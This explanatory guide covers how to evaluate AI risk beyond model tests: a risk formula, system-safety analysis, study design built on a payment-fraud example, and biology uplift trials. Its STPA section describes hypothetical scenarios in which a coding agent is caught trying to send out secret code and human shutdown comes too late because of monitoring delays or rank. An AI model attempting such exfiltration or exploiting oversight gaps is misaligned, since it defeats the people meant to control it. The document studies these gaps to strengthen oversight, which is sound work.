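# Evaluating human oversight, attacker behaviour and institutional response to AI risk

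## What a test of the model alone leaves out

Before an AI developer (a company that trains AI models) releases a new model, its staff and sometimes a government institute test it. Most of these tests are model evaluations: tests whose result depends only on a model's outputs or actions in a test setting. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions, or a task such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and counts how often it succeeds. Important decisions now depend on these counts. For instance, the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose a systemic risk, according to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). But whether an AI system harms anyone also depends on attackers, the people who supervise the system, and the institutions that must respond when something goes wrong. Researchers study these with other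 methods, including trials, field observation, work inside AI companies and reconstructing past incidents.

A result from December 2026 shows how much a model evaluation can establish. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that these two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*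 (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The score of twelve out of twelve on Zero Energy describes the model, but it doesn't show who would try to use such a model against a real company, whether anyone there would notice, or whether the company, the AI developer or a government would act in time. These are sociotechnical properties, meaning that they belong to people, organisations and models acting together and not to any one of them alone. Constantin wrote that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice is about noticing attacks and acting on them, and no score on Zero Energy could measure how well a given organisation does either.

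### The risk chain

A short formula, the risk chain, keeps these questions apart:

H = A × s × (1 − d)

H is the number of harmful events expected in a given period, such as a year. A is the number of attempts in that period. The letter s stands for the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody intervenes, and d for the chance that people or institutions stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. So 1 − d is the chance that nobody stops it.

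The chain resembles a fuller model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which breaks cyber risk into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that the steps of the attack succeed, and the resulting damage. Multiplying the first two gives A. H is the number of events, regardless of severity, so estimating losses in money or lives requires multiplying H by the average damage per event.

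Defences can change either s or d. A firewall works without anyone paying attention, so it lowers s. An analyst who spots an odd login and cuts the connection raises d.

The Zero Energy test helps to estimate only part of s, although its conditions fit the definition unusually well because the network had fixed controls and no defenders. The score describes one network and a model without its safeguards. A real attacker also has to get round the safeguards or find a model that lacks them, pick a target, and use the access to achieve the attack's purpose. Benchmarks that test a single skill cover even less of s. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a study that used expert judgement to convert benchmark scores into the chance that one step of an attack is achievable, which is one factor in s.

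A model test mostly cannot measure A, which depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, what else they could do instead and how much they fear arrest. But the terms affect each other. A $50 attack tempts people whom a $50,000 attack would not, so a test that records cost gives a hint about A. A defender who catches most intruders may also deter others.

The model test gives no estimate of d, and small errors in d matter a great deal. If d falls from 0.99 to 0.98, H doubles, just as it would if the number of attackers doubled. The value of d depends partly on a single company's staffing and alertness, and partly on resilience outside the company. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring this wider resilience to inform the management of AI risk.

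The chain also applies to accidents. A is then the number of faults an AI system makes, s is the chance that an uncorrected fault causes harm, and d is the chance that an overseer (a person whose job includes noticing and correcting the system's faults) or someone else catches the fault before it causes harm.

Quantifying AI risk takes more than test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk posed by attackers who make little or no use of AI, identifies which terms in its risk model can be informed by benchmark results, and uses expert estimates to link those results to the terms.

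### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes three layers of evaluation by what the evaluator studies. Capability evaluation covers the AI system and its technical parts. Human interaction evaluation covers the people using the system and what they produce with it. Systemic impact evaluation covers the institutions, economy and environment around both.

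The running example is misinformation. A capability test can show how often a model produces false statements. Whether readers believe them depends on who is reading and on whether the application labels the text as synthetic, so measuring belief requires a study with people. Damage to public knowledge also depends on factors such as fact-checkers and shared norms. Evaluators can detect the same risk at all three layers, and can work on the layers at the same time. The layers also overlap. When a tester tries to trick a model into helping with a crime, the model's answers are evidence about capability, and the effort the tester needed is evidence about human interaction.

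The idea behind the layers comes from system safety, a branch of engineering. Older safety practice examined each component for ways it could fail and added up the results. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this method fails where software and people interact freely, because accidents can arise from the interaction. They call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient".

Their review covered the evaluations known to the group up to 10 October 2023 and found that few tested human interaction or systemic impact. A follow-up by Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, searched the literature systematically up to 15 December 2023, covered more than 200 evaluations and found the same "context gap". The public repository behind the two surveys has 250 entries. Just over 200 (more than 80%) test capability, fewer than 30 (about 11%) test human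 interaction and 14 (about 6%) test systemic impact, while two lack a valid label. These shares are approximate because some evaluations appear more than once. The imbalance is just as clear for deliberate misuse, where only two entries test human interaction and none tests systemic impact.

Those figures are three years old, and the larger surveys since then count other things. Reuel and colleagues searched from July to October 2025 and examined 186 reports that AI developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, but they excluded effects on people and society. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 68% of them, the model answers a single isolated message, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. These results are consistent with the older figures but don't update them, because a survey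 of benchmarks cannot show how many studies of users exist.

A test can involve people and still evaluate only the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that most human participants serve as assessors. Google, for example, had experts judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The test did not measure whether a person could do more with the model than without it.

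Capability tests also do not always examine the product people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output changes with access to web search and with the mode of access, while standard benchmarks study a single point of access that end users generally never use. An organisation relying on such a benchmark cannot know whether the safety mechanisms its users encounter behave as they did in the test.

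### Whether safety is a property of a model

Some researchers go further and argue that most safety questions can't be answered by looking at a model alone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. For example, a phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary work email, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the model writing the email isn't given. The model therefore couldn't refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write emails altogether.

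They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is general biology, and the hard parts, such as getting materials and keeping cultures alive, happen outside the conversation with the model. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. They therefore argue that the main defences belong where attackers use the output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

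The essay concedes that it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its argument is mainly about misuse and, according to the essay, applies less strongly to bias or accidents. The essay accepts that studying the model itself is sensible when people rely on flawed legal or medical advice.

Other critics start from institutions. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) examines company safety frameworks alongside Californian and Chinese policy documents and concludes that they treat the model as the source of any failure, which makes "the model secure, not the system safe". An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute separates hazards, which could lead to harm, from harm itself. After Hurricane Katrina, the emphasis on the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but the harm,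 including nearly 1,400 deaths, came from the combination of the storm, the levee, weakened public services and other decaying infrastructure. Reducing one hazard may do little if the rest of the system stays the same. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes the system-safety view further and concludes that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice may be not to use general-purpose AI.

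The direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, makes the modest claim that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. Choosing between them takes skill, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. A stronger argument for testing models is that tests put a bound on what is possible. Before Zero Energy was run, a security planner could still hope that no model would get through a well-controlled network unaided. The test ruled that out, whatever attackers turn out to do. Tests are also cheap, fast and easy to repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run needed only about $50 of computing, and the institute could put an older model through the same network. Studies that rely on human raters are typically costly and slow, as Rauh and colleagues observe, and can expose the raters to disturbing material.

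A success proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because better tools or more patient testing might have changed the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the misuse of ordinary outputs. A model's test score cannot reveal an attacker's intentions, however good the test is. Their phishing example fits AI agents less well. An agent that breaks into a network carries out the whole attack, so it has most of the context that the email-writing model lacked, though it may not know whether the network's owner hired it to look for vulnerabilities. The defenders of model tests are right about capability, and the essay does not really dispute this. It recommends using adversarial tests as early warning of models that can automate a complex cyberattack, and having outsiders run them, since an AI developer has little reason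 to discover a danger it cannot fix. Zero Energy is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommended.

### Comparison groups, selection bias and validity

Studies of people and institutions stand or fall on a few ideas that matter less when the subject is a model in a box.

A comparison group shows what would have happened without the model. If 30% of volunteers complete a dangerous task with a model's help, the model's contribution is unclear until we know how many complete it with only a search engine. AI Snake Oil credits an OpenAI study of biological threats with using the internet as its baseline, which earlier studies had failed to do. But it objects that the study measured only the search for information, when an attacker also needs a laboratory and reagents. Zero Energy compares one model with another, GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't show how much a human attacker gains. Uplift trials measure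 that gain by having some people work with the model and others without it.

Selection bias arises when the cases a researcher can see differ systematically from the cases that matter. An AI developer that studies the accounts it has banned sees only the attackers it caught and may miss the careful ones. The surveys of evaluations have the same weakness. Rauh and colleagues searched English-language publications, so a company's unpublished research on its own users would not appear, and the true gap between the layers could be narrower than the repository suggests. More data of the same kind does not help, because a larger sample of caught attackers still excludes those who avoided detection.

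Validity here covers both whether a study measures the thing it names and whether its results hold outside the study, which is called external validity. As an example of the first, Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to harm. On external validity, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on transport, aerospace and pharmaceutical engineering to argue that safety metrics must apply to real-world performance.

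An accurate benchmark score can still lack external validity. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. If one receives one dangerous request in every thousand messages and the other one in every ten thousand, the first produces ten times as many harmful answers per message. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of real-world prevalence and found gaps of that size between systems with similar scores. Finding out how often users make dangerous requests requires studying the users.

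## From a threat scenario to a study design

Researchers design a study of users, attackers or staff mostly on paper. They first write out how the harm would happen and map who controls whom and what each person can see. They then look for the step where resolving uncertainty would most change a decision, and define the quantity to measure before choosing a method.

### Writing the scenario

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to start with what decision the results will inform and who will make it. The paper is written for people who test models, but the advice applies just as well to studies of people. In its example, a decision-maker has to decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and cares only about attacks in one jurisdiction over the next year. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluators don't need to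 write a nuclear scenario.

A hypothetical manufacturer pays several hundred suppliers by bank transfer. Its written policy requires clerks to phone a supplier before changing the supplier's bank details, and a second reviewer approves every change. The finance director must decide whether to keep this arrangement or pay for a separate team that only phones suppliers. She worries about fraudulent emails, some of which attackers now write with AI. Business email compromise, the wider category, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

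The scenario is a sequence of actions, each with a named actor:

1. An attacker finds out which firms supply the manufacturer.
2. The attacker decides whether to write the email by hand or use an AI model.
3. The attacker or the model drafts an email in the supplier's style, giving new bank details.
4. The manufacturer's email filter lets the message through.
5. A clerk enters the new details.
6. A second reviewer approves the change, and the next payment goes to the attacker.
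7. The real supplier asks where its money is, and the manufacturer asks its bank to recall the transfer.
8. The bank recovers the money or finds that the attacker has already moved it.

In the risk chain, the attacker's choices determine A, the filter lowers s, and the clerk, the reviewer and the bank together make up d.

How finely to split the steps is a matter of judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But experts who estimate narrow steps separately may each imagine a different attack, and their combined estimates then don't match any attack that could happen. Its rule is to keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step, and to stop where choosing the sub-steps would add more error than it removes. Dividing step 3 into research, drafting and translation would help little here, because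 the finance director can't act on any of them.

### Mapping control with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from system safety, shows what each person knows when they act, which a list of steps doesn't. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the kind of accident the method looks for with an example from car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices and, although no component had failed, the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

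In the first of STPA's four stages, the analyst names the losses that the people responsible cannot accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss when conditions are bad. For the manufacturer, the loss is money, and the hazard is a supplier record that contains a bank account the supplier doesn't own. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that no new account goes into the record until the supplier has confirmed it.

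In the second stage the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who can instruct whom (control actions) and what information comes back (feedback). The finance director sets the rules. The clerk proposes a change, and the reviewer can approve or hold it. The company can ask the bank to recall a payment. The feedback contains less information than the rules suggest. The clerk sees the email, but the reviewer sees only a form with the new account number and a ticked box marked "verified". The bank sees an account number and an amount.

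In the third stage, the analyst works out when each control action would be unsafe. Harm might follow if someone doesn't take the action, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For example, suppose the reviewer can hold a payment. She might never do so. She might hold a genuine payment, causing the supplier to stop delivering. She might act after the bank has sent the money. Or she might release the hold too soon, because the "supplier" has confirmed the new details by replying to the same email.

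In the fourth stage, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Many involve a wrong belief about the situation, known in STPA as a faulty process model. For example, the reviewer may believe that the clerk phoned the supplier, while the clerk ticked the box expecting the reviewer to check. In another scenario, a recall may go out late because only the finance director can request one and she is on a plane. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out a formal structure for this stage, so that beginners don't get stuck and others can look for gaps in the list of scenarios.

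### What STPA found in AI companies

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a generic AI developer whose coding agent changes the company's own code. They reconstructed the company from public documents and gave it three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. With a language model's help, they produced about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into about 30 general types.

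In several scenarios, the safety team has the power to shut the agent down but may use it too late, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. OpenAI has reported a 30-minute delay before review in its monitoring of coding agents, and an agent can do a lot in that time. In other scenarios, a software engineer stops checking an agent that has usually been right, each team assumes another is watching, or a false alarm makes staff less willing to act on the next warning. A model evaluation might measure how often the agent writes harmful code, but it wouldn't measure how long people take to stop the agent.

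The same researchers used a related method to look for gaps in published safety frameworks. They found a named officer who could authorise temporary deployment of a model before a full audit, but no named person with the authority to pause or restrict one. They acknowledge that such a person may well exist inside these companies, but outsiders can't check.

Rank matters too. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an AI company that uses an agent it doesn't trust. In one scenario, security staff detect the agent trying to send out secret code but delay the shutdown because they can't overrule research leaders who want to finish their work.

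None of this shows that the problems occur. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, declined to rank their scenarios, and expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents. The evidence on STPA's efficiency is favourable but comes largely from its supporters. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Mylius cites an account, also co-written by Thomas, of a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

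STPA is therefore best used to decide where to look. A map drawn from a rulebook also shows how managers imagine the work, so the researcher should watch people do it. A researcher who spends a morning with the manufacturer's clerks might find that they tick "verified" without phoning anyone.

### Finding the step that matters to the decision

For each step, the researcher checks whether the decision would change between the lowest and highest plausible values. The most uncertain step is often the wrong one to study, because the decision may be the same across its whole range.

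In the fraud scenario, the greatest uncertainty is probably how many attackers use AI and how often. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on a ransomware scenario. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

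Crime statistics don't reliably show how much business email compromise involves AI. The FBI linked just over $30 million of losses from this fraud to AI in 2025, about 1% of the total lost to it, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The true share could be far higher, because victims often can't tell whether AI wrote an email.

The finance director doesn't need to know whether a person or a model wrote a false request, because a phone call to the real supplier exposes it either way. An AI developer deciding whether to restrict its model's help with business emails would have to study attackers' choices, because its decision depends on them.

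How much the bank can recall is also uncertain. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes a team that asks US banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2025 the team handled 3,574 cases and froze $507 million of the $833 million lost, or 61%. These cases had to meet the team's criteria, so a typical victim may do worse. But even a good recall rate leaves the manufacturer with heavy losses on large payments, and a slightly higher or lower rate is unlikely to change the director's mind.

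The second reviewer's performance could change the decision about whether to hire a team of callers. If she stops nearly every false request that the clerk lets through, the team would be a waste of money, but if she misses most of them, the present arrangement gives little protection. Both outcomes are plausible, so her review is the step to study.

When an expert supplies the plausible range, the researcher can check how carefully the expert is reading by including some false values. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports such a check, in which a cybersecurity reviewer received twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and objected to all three. Only one reviewer was tested, but the check takes almost no effort.

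### Defining the quantity

"How good is the second reviewer?" is too vague to measure. A usable definition states the quantity, the population, the comparison and the period:

- **Quantity:** the share of false requests, among those the clerk has already passed, that the reviewer stops before any payment leaves.
- **Population:** all the manufacturer's second reviewers, with their normal workload.
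- **Comparison:** the same reviewers when a trial team of callers has contacted the supplier first.
- **Period:** six months, including the end of the financial year, when the workload is heaviest.

The words "already passed" matter because the clerk removes the clumsy forgeries, which leaves the reviewer with a harder set. A study that showed her every forgery would overstate how well she detects the ones that reach her. The researcher must also count the genuine requests that she holds up, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every forgery. If the director wants to know whether AI makes matters worse, half the false requests can be written by AI and half by people.

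The director should then say what result would change her mind. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds to be easy to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result has crossed them. They want any arguments about a threshold to take place during the design. For example, the director might write down that she will fund the new team if reviewers miss more than one false request in ten. If she waits for the results, it's too easy to decide that whatever rate the study found is acceptable.

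A badly chosen quantity is usually attractive because it is easy to collect. The manufacturer could report that it has a verification policy and that every clerk has signed it and completed the training. These figures would all stay the same if the clerks stopped phoning suppliers tomorrow, so none of them measures whether the policy works. A figure is also suspect if managers can improve it without making fraud any harder, for instance by splitting one policy into three.

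Carlucci and colleagues make the same distinction for AI developers. A published framework can show that a control exists, but whether it still works depends on things that change from month to month, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per human reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules.

IC3's "recovery rate" is a sensible figure with a misleading name. It is the money frozen divided by the money lost, and frozen money hasn't yet been refunded. Because the rate counts dollars rather than cases, one large success can outweigh dozens of small failures.

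### Choosing a method

Once the researcher has decided what quantity to measure, the method is often fairly obvious. The costs below are ranked only roughly, and they depend heavily on how much access the researcher already has.

| Method | What it can establish | Usual bias | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Whether people do a task better with a model than without it | Participants know whether they have the model; volunteers differ from real attackers | High |
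| Field observation | Whether and how real attackers use AI | Researchers see mainly the attackers who get caught or talk openly | Medium |
| Reviewer experiment | What share of known faults reviewers catch, and how many sound items they reject | People look harder when they suspect a test | Medium |
| Work logs | How long reviews take and how often reviewers reject something | Faults that nobody noticed leave no record | Low, once the company grants access |
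| Inside access | Who can stop a model, and whether staff follow the written procedure | The company influences what assessors see | High |
| Incident reconstruction | What people did, in what order and how quickly | Only incidents that came to light are available; hindsight makes the right choice look obvious | Low to medium |
| Exercise | Whether people know their roles and can reach a decision in time | People are more alert and cooperative than in a real emergency | Low to medium |

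The manufacturer's question calls for a reviewer experiment, in which the researcher places false requests among the real ones. Reading the work logs first makes sense, because if they show that reviewers approve most changes within a few seconds, the director may have her answer without an experiment. If she later studies the bank's part, an exercise could measure how long her staff take to request a recall.

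A trial would suit a different question, such as whether AI helps inexperienced fraudsters write more convincing emails. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that such studies are expensive and that their results go out of date quickly, because each tests a particular model. They are also hard to keep impartial. In a randomised study reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people reproduced the computations of 20 research papers with and without AI agents. All five were co-authors of the study, so they may have hoped for a particular result. The team published detailed session logs, which let others check the work but do not remove this possible source of bias.

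The same method name can cover different kinds of test. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observed three public events. They found that "red-teaming" an AI system mostly means prompting it until it misbehaves, whereas red-teaming in other fields often exposes gaps in an organisation. A manufacturer that ordered a red-team test of its payments process could therefore receive either a test of how its AI system responds to prompts or a search for gaps in its organisation.

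### What to settle before collecting data

Before the study starts, the researcher should register the analysis plan by leaving a dated copy with a public registry or a neutral third party. The plan states the main quantity, the number of false requests, the threshold, and the rules for excluding data, such as data from a reviewer who has guessed which requests are tests. Without a registered plan, a researcher who dislikes the main result can present a more favourable one as the main result. Medicine already has checklists that researchers can use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites SPIRIT, which lists what a trial's protocol should contain, and CONSORT, which covers how to report the trial.

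Some researchers think this model is wrong for studies of AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, partly because regulators don't currently need a single go or no-go answer from them, and that researchers should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do. That is a fair argument for exploratory research, but the finance director does have a go or no-go decision to make, and a description without a threshold would let everyone find support for what they already believed. Her researcher can register the threshold and still interview the reviewers afterwards.

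An independent ethics board should review the plan, because the experiment deceives people at work. The company can tell reviewers that tests will appear in the next six months, without saying which requests are false, and let them decline to take part. Managers should see only totals, so that nobody loses a job over a missed test. The payment system must block payments to every planted account, even if both the clerk and the reviewer approve them.

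The study may also produce material that would help a criminal, such as the emails that fooled the most reviewers. The researcher can publish the success rates, keep the emails under restricted access and set a date for deleting them. If the study finds an urgent weakness, such as a bank that doesn't read recall requests at weekends, the researcher should tell the bank at once. For AI developers' operational data, Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing totals or edited figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. An attacker could also use exact details of what a company monitors to work out what it doesn't monitor.

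Finally, the contract must say who can block publication. If companies can veto studies that embarrass them, the published record will contain mostly flattering ones, and readers will be unable to tell what is missing. A reasonable contract gives the manufacturer a few weeks to ask to remove listed items, such as account numbers and supplier names, but no power over the findings. It also requires the researcher to mark each removal and names an outsider to settle disputes.

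## Trials that compare people with and without a model

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In the risk chain, an uplift trial shows how much the model raises s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not how it affects A, the number of attempts.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers gave 153 novices five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They chose a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

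### The steps of a trial

Researchers first decide what kind of person the participants should represent. Hong and colleagues wanted people without laboratory skills, so they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half of all participants had a background in the biological sciences.

Participants are then randomly assigned to work with or without the model. If they could choose, the most motivated might pick the model, and the effect of their motivation would look like an effect of AI. Random assignment tends to balance even traits that nobody has measured, such as patience or steady hands. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the draw.

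Both groups could use search engines, videos, textbooks and research databases. The model group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked the internet group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. They blocked email and messaging for everyone, because help from people with biology training would have distorted the comparison. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted that they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

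Before being assigned to groups, all participants had four hours of training in how to use AI models. Without training, a trial may mostly measure unfamiliarity with the software. The participants then had 39 sessions of four hours each, with unlimited attempts at each task. If participants have too little time, almost everyone fails, and the trial can't show a difference between the groups.

Researchers must also fix the main outcome in advance. In this trial, the main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling DNA) and virus production. The remaining tasks tested basic pipetting and measuring RNA. Success on a single task was a secondary outcome.

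Finally, the people who score the work don't know who had the model. The participants inevitably know, which may affect how hard they try. In one trial, two couriers collected samples labelled only with code names and mixed the groups together before other staff measured them. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production, because the participants' limited supplies had made the original one unrealistic. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't have picked a threshold to favour either.

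### Difference, ratio and odds

If m is the share of people who succeed with the model and c is the share who succeed without it, uplift can be measured as the difference m − c or the ratio m ÷ c.

The ratio of two success rates and the difference between them can give opposite impressions of a model's effect. If a model raises success from 1 person in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the ratio is 3, but the difference is only 0.2 percentage points. If it raises success from 60% to 80%, the ratio is only 1.33, but the difference is 20 points, or one extra success for every five people who try.

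The ratio of the success rates with and without a model shows how H, the expected number of harmful events, changes if the number of attempts and the defences stay the same. If the chance of success triples, so does H. Multiplying the difference between the rates by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. A difference of 0.2 percentage points produces 20 extra successes a year from ten thousand attempts, but almost none from ten. Studies should therefore publish both success rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

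The ratio is unstable when few people in the comparison group succeed. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without, a ratio of 0.79. If only two people without models had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 2, and if none had, it would have been infinite. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro and colleagues want the ratio to be the standard measure, and treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. That is sensible when the comparison group is large, but with ten people in each group, one lucky success by someone with a model could make the ratio infinite.

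Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% success rate means odds of 0.25. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio, but when success is common it is further from 1. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 80% gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, twice the ordinary ratio.

### Results of the laboratory trial

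Access to a model made no detectable difference to the main outcome. Each 95% interval in the table shows the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
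| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Success rates were about four percentage points higher with the model in both pipetting and RNA measurement. But the ratio of the success rates with and without the model was only 1.05 for pipetting, which most people managed, and 1.58 for RNA measurement, which few did. Every interval in the table includes no effect.

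The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without. That difference is statistically significant, but it is one of many comparisons. The comparison also excludes people who dropped out after being assigned to a group, which weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

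Models seem to have helped people get started. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with the model was ahead on 21 of them. A statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the true effect was positive. This estimate is a best guess from an unplanned analysis, which the researchers added because so few people had succeeded.

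Participants with models became less impressed with them over the weeks, while participants without one became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Novices working at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work that people could finish at a computer. The study used eight sets of biology tests, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

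Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each person alternated between working with and without models, and so served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer programming tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, an increase of about 12 percentage points that made it about 3.4 times as high. The paper's abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the claim, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

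The novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. On a virology troubleshooting test, they scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts with internet access scored 22%. However, the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question, and the novices had up to 90. The exception was a long virology task, on which people without models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%. The researchers gave all the participants the key scientific paper for this task, which left less for a model to find, and accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

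Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the models scored 49% and novices with model access scored 25%. Some novices evidently ignored or altered good answers from the models.

The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of questions, because the same ten people supplied all the answers and most written questions went to only two people. Someone in the comparison condition may have used a model on another device, which would have made the models look less useful than they were.

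### Why the results differ

Both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap between their results. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the laboratory trial's interval for the ratio ends at 2.62 and the computer study's interval for the odds ratio starts at 2.63. The two measures are nearly the same when success is this rare.

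The kind of work probably matters most. A computer test requires only an answer, which a novice can copy from the model. In a laboratory, the novice also has to carry out the answer using unfamiliar equipment, notice when something has gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Experts had also written the test questions in precise terms, whereas the laboratory participants had only a broad goal and had to work out what to ask.

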